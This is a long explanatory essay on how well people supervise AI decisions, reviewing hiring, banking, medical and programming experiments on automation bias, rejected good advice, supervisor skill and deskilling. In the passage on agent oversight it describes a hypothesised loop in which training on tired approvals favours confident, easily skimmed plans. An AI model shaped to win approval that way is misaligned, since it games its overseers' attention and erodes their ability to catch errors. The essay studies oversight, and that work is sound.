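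The fair AI removed the advantage for women. It did not stop German participants from preferring Germans, so an organisation can buy a model that ignores nationality and still get biased decisions from the people who use it. With the discriminatory AI, participants chose Italians less often than without it. Its effect on women is less clear, because the main text of the 2025 report describes a smaller advantage for women, while its summary and the 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues describe a bias against them. The shift was clearest among male participants, who favoured women when they decided alone and men when they had the discriminatory AI. These effects are shown in charts without figures, so it is hard to say how large they were.

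Participants also rejected good advice. Recruiters with the discriminatory AI hired people who averaged 59.9 correct sums, while the people it recommended averaged 64.8. Bankers with the discriminatory AI got back 109.8 points on average and would have got 119.8 by following it. These gaps probably overstate how useful the advice was, because the models had been trained on the same 528 people the professionals were choosing between. But professionals who decided alone did no better than chance, with a sensitivity, in signal detection terms, close to zero.

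In later interviews, thirteen participants generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. That attitude matters here because the discriminatory AI was also more accurate. Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't show how common the attitude is among recruiters and bankers, but they suggest that some people notice a bias and decide that correcting it is not their job.

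The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions made with its help had turned out well. They believed they were better than the AI at judging "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview, but without feedback they couldn't tell whether they were right.

### Equally qualified candidates

People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited US adults online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. These four were about equally qualified. The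 fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose them. They analysed 1,526 rounds from 528 participants.

Everyone completed one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied or reversed the preferences they had measured in three real language models. In the severely biased round, the AI recommended only candidates from one group. Participants had to pick three people, so they always favoured one group by inviting both of its members and only one from the other. The table shows how often they favoured the White candidates.

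| Recommendations | High-status jobs: White share of AI's picks | High-status jobs: participants favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: White share of AI's picks | Low-status jobs: participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
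| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Only severe bias produced measurable resistance, and not much of it.

The 90 per cent figure does not mean that 90 per cent of the people invited were White. With severe bias towards White candidates for high-status jobs, the figures imply that participants invited about 95 per cent of the qualified White candidates and 55 per cent of the others. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold. With moderate bias the ratio is about 0.71, which is also below the threshold, and without AI it is almost exactly 1.

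Yet it would be hard to identify a participant's mistake in any single round. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so any three of them made a defensible shortlist, and using the AI's recommendation to break a tie once is sensible. The discrimination appears only in the combined results of many rounds. The candidates' similarity may also explain part of the difference from the Joint Research Centre's results. The applicants in that study differed in education, income and age, and the professionals had their own (mostly unhelpful) ideas about which of these mattered, whereas the Washington participants often had little besides the AI's recommendation to help them choose between candidates.

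Participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them were only partly protected from its bias. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed their choices by only 4 per cent on average, but severe bias that went against the stereotypes, such as recommending only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, changed them by 49 per cent. These participants may have recognised only the familiar prejudice. A supervisor who looks only for the kinds of discrimination they expect could also miss others.

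Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Participants took an implicit association test either before or after screening the résumés. The test, which some employers use in bias training, times how quickly people sort words and pictures, here related to race and social status. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, by up to 13 per cent. This evidence is weak because, although the order of the tasks and the status of the job had a significant combined effect, none of the individual comparisons was significant. The researchers also reported no significant interaction between the order of the tasks and the AI's advice, so the test may have made people's choices less stereotyped without making them any more independent of the AI.

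### Physicians with wrong advice

It is often debatable whether a recommendation in a hiring experiment was wrong, but medical researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis, and some have planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

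A later randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used a real language model and physicians who had studied its weaknesses. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy each worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70 per cent did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the average reasoning score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 14 points lower with the errors.

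That gap may overstate automation bias. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the help that the other group received, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. To separate lost help from harm, a trial needs a third group with no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study with such a baseline, in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

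Asking physicians for their own answer first makes it possible to count how often they follow wrong AI advice and how often they reject correct advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each on skin disease. The physicians answered, saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. The AI's mistakes were real ones, not planted by the researchers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

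In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The physician adopted the AI's answer in 110 of these and rejected it in 61. In another 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these and switched to the AI's in 17. Physicians made the right choice about 64 per cent of the time in both situations. But because the AI was usually right when they disagreed, rejecting good advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting bad advice. An employer who worried only about automation bias would have missed the more common error, although a few of the 17 errors could do more harm than all of the 61 if they led to a dangerous treatment.

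Citations made the physicians more willing to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong and a physician thought that none of its sources supported the answer, the physician kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been more plausible in other ways. Even so, employers should not assume that adding sources to an AI's output will make its errors easier to catch. Explanations may not be enough either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

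Some trials with professionals look far more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations, or 0.6 per cent, and just 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. Accuracy improved more often than it fell. But the 0.6 per cent is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI gave no wrong advice. If an AI is wrong in 1 case in 100 and its users accept every error, they will adopt a wrong suggestion in only 1 per cent of cases. A low rate of harm can therefore come from a good AI, good supervision or both. The overall rate may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, but it can't show whether the pathologists would notice if the tool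 began to fail.

Physicians can also leave good advice unused without rejecting it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used GPT-4 had to write their own questions, so some may never have seen the answer it gave the researchers.

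### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

People can do better with AI advice than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Researchers call it augmentation when a person does better with AI than without it, and synergy when the two together do better than either alone (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example of augmentation without synergy, in which people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent.

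In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses came in decision tasks and the gains in creating content. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually made the result worse than the AI's own, but when the person was better, the two together did better than either alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss, which left some hope that the loss would disappear with newer systems.

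People working with AI still do worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, describe a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically as papers appear. The version they describe covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. It includes only generative AI, and hardly any of its studies were in the same researchers' 2024 analysis. The shortfall was 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 2024. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in 2024. If scores follow a bell curve, a shortfall of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen result from the better party working alone would beat a randomly chosen joint result about 60 per cent of the time.

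In the new analysis, results were also better, by both standards, when the person and the AI divided the task between them. Dividing the task may therefore help, though the studies that did so may have differed in other ways. The finding fits the override calculation, which suggests that reviewers do better when they step in only where they know something the AI does not.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. AI agents also chose the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. More fundamentally, most participants were using AI to complete a task and were seldom supervising it, and some studies measured speed or creativity instead of errors caught. The analysis undermines the common assumption that a person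 plus an AI must be at least as good as the AI alone, but it can't establish how well a trained supervisor with a clear brief would do.

Changing whether the physician or the AI gives an opinion first may not be enough either. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI did when diagnosing alone.

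### Would real supervisors do better?

These experiments may underrate real supervisors, who know their work, have more at stake and deal with real people. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a recruiter who followed the discriminatory AI throughout would have earned only about 84 cents more, and a banker about 43 cents more. The task was also odd, because HR managers don't learn at work to guess from someone's age and income how many sums that person can do in five minutes. In the interviews and workshops, participants asked for a CV, details of an applicant's circumstances and other information they would normally have.

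Real supervisors can also investigate before they overturn a decision, but no participant in these hiring experiments could phone a referee or pass a doubtful case to a colleague.

The claim that participants failed because they were untrained is much weaker. The Joint Research Centre tested working professionals, 44 per cent with more than five years' experience in their field. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants' hiring experience did not help predict their choices. The physicians who received planted errors had taken a course on AI, although that trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

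Experiments can also overstate how well people supervise AI. In the mammography study, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave an attentive radiologist plenty of chances to become suspicious. Someone who sees one error in several hundred outputs has far fewer chances. Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching, work for about an hour or less and have no manager who resents overrides. The Washington team limited each round to four minutes because real recruiters also work quickly.

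More realistic studies give mixed evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI suggestions that reached physicians while they were still talking to a simulated patient, and also found signs of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers concluded that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. But the notes would also look similar if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, and the comparison does not measure how many wrong assessments physicians rejected.

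The exact rates from these experiments therefore shouldn't be applied to a bank or a hospital. But the objection is not a good reason to assume that supervisors there would do better than the laboratory participants.

### Reviewing one case and watching many

The experiments support having people review AI advice case by case for some purposes. Physicians usually became more accurate with AI advice, and they rejected many of its mistakes. When a decision can't be left to the AI for legal or common-sense reasons, this improvement over unaided people is worth having. The experiments give much less support to the idea that such review removes bias. Professionals who knew that their AI discriminated did not follow it any less, and people choosing among equally good candidates reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly.

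More careful reading would probably not have solved the problem in the Washington experiment. The moderately biased AI gave 74 per cent of its recommendations for high-status jobs to White candidates. A supervisor would need to see about 33 recommendations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that bias at the usual 5 per cent significance level, but each participant saw only one round of moderately biased recommendations. The researchers could measure the bias because they pooled the choices of hundreds of people.

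None of these experiments tested system-level oversight. No participant could look up selection rates by group, compare the AI's errors across months, change a threshold or suspend the system. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and review overrides for bias. This seems sensible given their results, but they did not test it. A direct test would plant a bias or a gradual fault in the system, give some supervisors only individual cases and others the pooled records as well, and measure how long each group took to find the problem and whether their repair worked. It would also need to let some supervisors find a fault that their employer would prefer to keep, because the interviews suggest that good data alone would not lead everyone to act.

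## Whether supervisory skill can be taught, and how it is lost

An employer who wants supervisors to catch more errors than these participants did can choose people who are good at the work or train the people it already has. But the best loan officer may not be the best supervisor of a lending model, because research on people working with chatbots suggests that doing a task alone and doing it with AI are overlapping but separate abilities.

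### Ability with AI and ability alone

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked alone first, when people were right 55.5 per cent of the time, and then with one of two chatbots, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working with GPT-4o raised their chance of a right answer by about 24 percentage points. Working with Llama raised it by about 16, although Llama on its own was right only 39 per cent of the time.

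The researchers then estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. A model with both abilities predicted answers clearly better than a model with only one. The highest correlation they found between the two abilities was 0.64. Squaring that figure shows that people's ability when working alone accounts for about 41 per cent of the differences in their ability with AI, or at most about 62 per cent allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. The best loan officer is therefore a reasonable first guess for the supervisor's job, but may not be the best person for it.

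People who worked well with the chatbots were better at theory of mind, which means working out what someone else knows and intends. Riedl and Weidmann looked for signs of this skill in each person's messages to the chatbot. It predicted how well people worked with AI but not how well they worked alone, and when a person showed more of it than usual, the chatbot's reply tended to be better.

This doesn't prove that the same people would supervise well. They could have scored highly by asking clear questions, noticing mistakes or sensibly accepting answers they could not have found themselves, and the score does not distinguish between these.

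A supervisor of AI agents also has to get information out of them. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of people and six teams of AI agents through puzzles such as finding the cause of a fault in a machine. Each team member held some of the clues, and the leader had to collect them by asking questions and then give the probability of each possible answer. Leaders whose skill was one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the puzzles, while those one standard deviation below average solved 10 per cent.

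Leaders' scores with people and with AI correlated at 0.81, and still at 0.69 after the researchers controlled for "hard" skills such as solving puzzles alone and typing quickly. (Both figures are corrected for measurement error; the raw correlations were 0.67 and 0.52.) Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but didn't write more words. They also did better on tests of reasoning, economic decision-making and reading emotions. Age, gender, ethnicity and education made no clear difference.

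People who overrated their own performance were more eager to lead AI teams, which is a reason not to choose supervisors just by asking for volunteers. The puzzles tested whether leaders could gather and combine clues, but didn't test whether they could spot a false one. Someone who managed people well might therefore be good at questioning AI agents and still believe a wrong answer.

### Testing for the right skill

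Asking people how much they trust an AI does not measure whether they can catch its errors. Researchers increasingly measure "appropriate reliance" instead. The definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

A test made up only of AI errors would not show whether people accept the AI's suggestions when they are correct. In one experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), non-experts did an art task in which 5 of the AI's suggestions were misleading and 19 were correct. On the misleading ones, their accuracy fell from 51 to 34 per cent. People who held up better on those tended to do worse on the 19 questions where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). An employer who tested candidates only on planted errors would have picked these people, many of whom were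 probably just sceptical of everything the AI suggested.

In a similar dermatology test, misleading advice reduced professionals' accuracy less, from 51 to 44 per cent. They kept a correct first answer about 85 per cent of the time. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only about 10 per cent of the time.

### Feedback and track records

The most obvious training is to let people practise and tell them when the AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received the right answer after each question learned within a few rounds to rely more on an accurate language model and less on an inaccurate one. But they could learn this without getting better at recognising a wrong answer, and a supervisor who learns only that the AI is usually right may accept every answer it gives.

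Outside a laboratory, feedback also tends to come late or not at all, as the researchers point out for financial and career advice. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes would avoid the wait, provided the model still makes the same kinds of error.

People adjust slowly when a system gets worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports that when an AI's quality was lowered partway through a test, people's performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered. A supervisor who trained on an earlier model may therefore need a warning when the model changes.

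A short demonstration of a system's performance can have a similar effect to feedback. *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025) studied people who matched faces or predicted whether offenders would reoffend. Inaccurate systems had the most influence when the task was hard, which is when people most need good advice. Showing people beforehand how well a system performed brought their trust closer to its real accuracy and reduced their reliance on inaccurate systems. The participants were not experts, so police officers or judges might respond differently.

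A track record that showed where errors occur could guide a supervisor's checks as well as adjust their trust. In the earlier example, the system wrongly approves 2 per cent of 9,000 claims and wrongly refuses 15 per cent of 1,000, an overall error rate of 3.3 per cent. The overall rate alone gives a supervisor no reason to check one case before another, but a supervisor who knows both rates can start with the 1,000 refusals and see 150 of the 330 errors by reading a tenth of the decisions.

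Estévez Almenzar's thesis includes an exploratory test of this idea on face matching. People checked the computer's answers, starting with the least certain. Having them check the face pairs on which two models disagreed first improved the combined accuracy of people and computer further. The reviewers spent their time on cases where their judgement was more likely to help, though they had not become more skilled.

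### Teaching about AI, and deciding first

There is little evidence that general AI literacy, which EU law already obliges employers to support, helps people catch errors. The trial that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice could not show whether the physicians' course had helped them. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as biases do, and training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results. A doctor who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong diagnosis because they don't know the disease. In the Washington hiring experiment, the bias-awareness test did not measurably reduce the AI's influence.

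Another common suggestion is that people record their own decision before seeing the AI's. This gives the employer a record of who changed their mind, but it doesn't stop people from abandoning correct answers. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. They might have done so more often if they had seen the AI's answer first, but the study did not test that.

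Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is more useful if the organisation keeps the person's judgement and the AI's separate, then combines them by a rule. *Beyond AI advice* finds that this generally gives more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. In one dataset, showing the advice would have worked as well only if people had become much better at telling good advice from bad.

The earlier example of an AI that is right in 90 per cent of diagnoses and a doctor in 80 per cent shows why. If the doctor overrules the AI whenever they disagree, 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses contain 200 errors. If they instead decide separately, a second doctor, also right 80 per cent of the time, can settle their 260 disagreements. The total then falls to 72 errors if everyone's mistakes are independent, compared with 100 for the AI alone, even though nobody has learned anything. In practice the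 hospital has to pay the second doctor, and the gain would be smaller because doctors often find the same cases difficult.

### Explanations

Many designers hope that explanations will help people see when an AI is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this in an experiment with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw an explanation, separate advice based on each type of input, or both. The table shows how often people accepted correct advice and overrode incorrect advice.

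| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice or overrode incorrect advice |
|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% |
| Plus advice for each type of input | 63.1% |
| Plus explanations | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 66.9% |

The four groups differed only in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they told correct advice from incorrect. Following the AI more often raised scores because its advice was usually correct, so the higher scores are not proof that explanations make people better supervisors. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 75 per cent, more than any of the groups.

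Across all groups, people overrode 39 per cent of the incorrect advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice, a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.3. Because a quarter of the advice was wrong, overriding would have reduced errors only if people had overridden incorrect advice at more than three times the rate for correct advice. They did so at only 1.4 times the rate.

Riedl and Weidmann found much the same when they reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not ask questions about it. People gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. But in the chatbot data, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The tasks and systems also differed, so the comparison does not prove that conversation explains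 the result. Still, being able to question a system may well help a supervisor more than a ready-made explanation.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Training also has to last, and supervising a machine may undo it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recounts the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument, in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses both skill and awareness of the situation. The operator then has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most and when the operator is least prepared.

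Applied to a lending office, the argument is that officers learn to recognise a doubtful application by reading thousands of them. If the bank buys a model that decides the easy cases, and later most of the hard ones, the officers watch the model and read far fewer applications, so their judgement fades. If the model then starts approving people it should refuse, the bank will expect the officers to notice, but they will be less able to.

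If Bainbridge is right, the earlier calculations overestimated how well people supervise good systems. They assumed that the supervisor's hit rate stayed at 70 per cent as the AI improved, but loss of practice would lower it.

Her argument covers two kinds of loss that need different evidence. Experienced people may lose a skill, and newcomers may never acquire it. The best-known test of the first comes from colonoscopy, and several tests of the second come from programming.

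### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the study for the American College of Gastroenterology. Once the centres had the system, doctors used it on some days and not on others, and the researchers compared only the examinations done without it.

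Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce such a fall, though the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Some researchers suspect that the AI changed how the doctors searched for adenomas. In a separate eye-tracking study that Zhou cites, people moved their eyes less across the screen when the AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something.

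The study was observational, and the patients seen before and after the AI arrived differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen, but other differences may have gone unrecorded. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so doctors may have been busier. The study also found no significant change in advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

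A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through a period without AI, a period with it and another without it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the earlier study, so the different results did not come from competing research groups.

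| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI, before | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Detection without AI, later | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
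| When the later examinations took place | While doctors were using AI on other days | After the AI had gone |

Neither change in the Norwegian trial was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have suffered a temporary effect that fades once people stop using AI. This is plausible and would be good news for hospitals that can switch the AI off for a while, but less so for those that use it every day, because the timing of the Polish study is closer to their situation.

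The Norwegian result is also weaker than it looks. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one, is within the margin of error. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors did find more with AI, but the trial lasted long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

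However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, differences between individuals could easily explain the result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five randomised trials, concludes that AI helps trainees find more adenomas while they are using it, and names their later unaided performance as the priority for research.

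Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. It is a good reason for any hospital that uses AI to measure how well its doctors perform without it, but it is too weak to support the common claim that AI has made doctors worse.

### Learning to code with AI

The evidence on newcomers is stronger because researchers could randomly assign people to use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI.

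The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, the part of the quiz closest to a supervisor's job, which involves finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

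Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Four participants let it write all the code and averaged 39 per cent. Another four repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code and averaged 24 per cent, while taking longer than anyone else. Seven asked only conceptual questions, solved their own errors and averaged 65 per cent. Two had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more able ones may simply have asked better questions.

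The assistant in that experiment was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expected more independent coding agents to harm learning further. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

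Students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate programs, but they understood their own code much less well. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically or pasted the instructions straight into it tended to understand the least. Nearly everyone with the agent did well, so prior skill no longer predicted how good the finished program was, though it still predicted who understood the code. An employer who judged these students by their programs would have had trouble telling which of them could supervise the agent.

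The result has limits that matter for supervision. Students answered most questions from memory, while a reviewer can open the file. There was also no clear gap on questions about what would happen if a piece of code were changed, which is arguably what a reviewer most needs to know. When students later had to extend their programs without the agent, those who had used it did no worse overall, apparently because they started from better code. But among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

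Both experiments show that people can learn less about a task by finishing it with AI than by doing more of the work themselves. But the experiments lasted a few hours at most and tested people on work that was new to them, so they cannot show whether someone who already programs well would forget how, or whether slower learners would catch up after a few months on the job.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

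Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and reports faster than anyone can read them, and keeps stopping to ask for permission. The person approving these requests is often also the user who wants the job finished. After approving many routine actions, the person stops paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging the next request.

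AI systems may add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's power stations did not have. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next careless approval more likely.

Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and report no new experiment. Their account of attention is easier to accept than their account of lasting damage, for which the colonoscopy evidence is mixed. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This distinction is fair, but it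 does not show that people can't learn to handle agents.

The first group of remedies from Mitchell and colleagues adds deliberate friction. The supervisor might have to write down a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. But if each question takes 30 seconds and the agent requests approval 200 times a day, the supervisor spends 100 minutes a day on them and will soon type anything to dismiss them. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore let agents do routine things within fixed limits, group related actions into one review, and reserve hard stops for actions with serious consequences. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

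Employers could also change the working day by enforcing breaks, sharing long tasks between shifts, and rotating people between supervising and doing the work without AI. Regular practice without AI follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. A modest amount might be enough if the Norwegian researchers are right that any loss is temporary, but no study described here has tested how much is needed. Employers would also have to make sure that the practice happens. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings.

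Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors and giving supervisors a break or retraining when they miss them. Ten planted errors are too few to measure a supervisor's skill precisely, since someone who catches 5 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. Reliably detecting a fall from 70 to 50 per cent takes roughly 90 planted errors before the fall and 90 after, so it makes more sense to pool a team's results than to judge one person on a single afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also surveillance, and that managers may be tempted to use it for performance reviews.

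### Which skills can lapse

Some loss of skill may be harmless. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular periods with the AI off.

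The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* calls for a supervisor who could still do the whole job without AI. For many jobs this is too strict. Someone who supervises a credit model needs to be able to read an application and tell whether a refusal makes sense, but does not need to be able to calculate the model's scores by hand. If the bank plans to process loans manually when the model fails, it needs enough staff who can do that, but the supervisor does not have to be one of them.

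A better rule is to keep the skills that people need where the AI is weak. In colonoscopy, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI's benefits are smaller or inconsistent for sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth that looks quite different from an ordinary adenoma. The AI may not mark these lesions, so a doctor who has learned to wait for its marker could miss one. Budzyń and colleagues did not count these lesions in their main result, and they agree that any loss of skill might be greater for this type of growth. A hospital could let doctors rely on AI for the growths it finds well, while regularly testing the doctors on the ones it misses.

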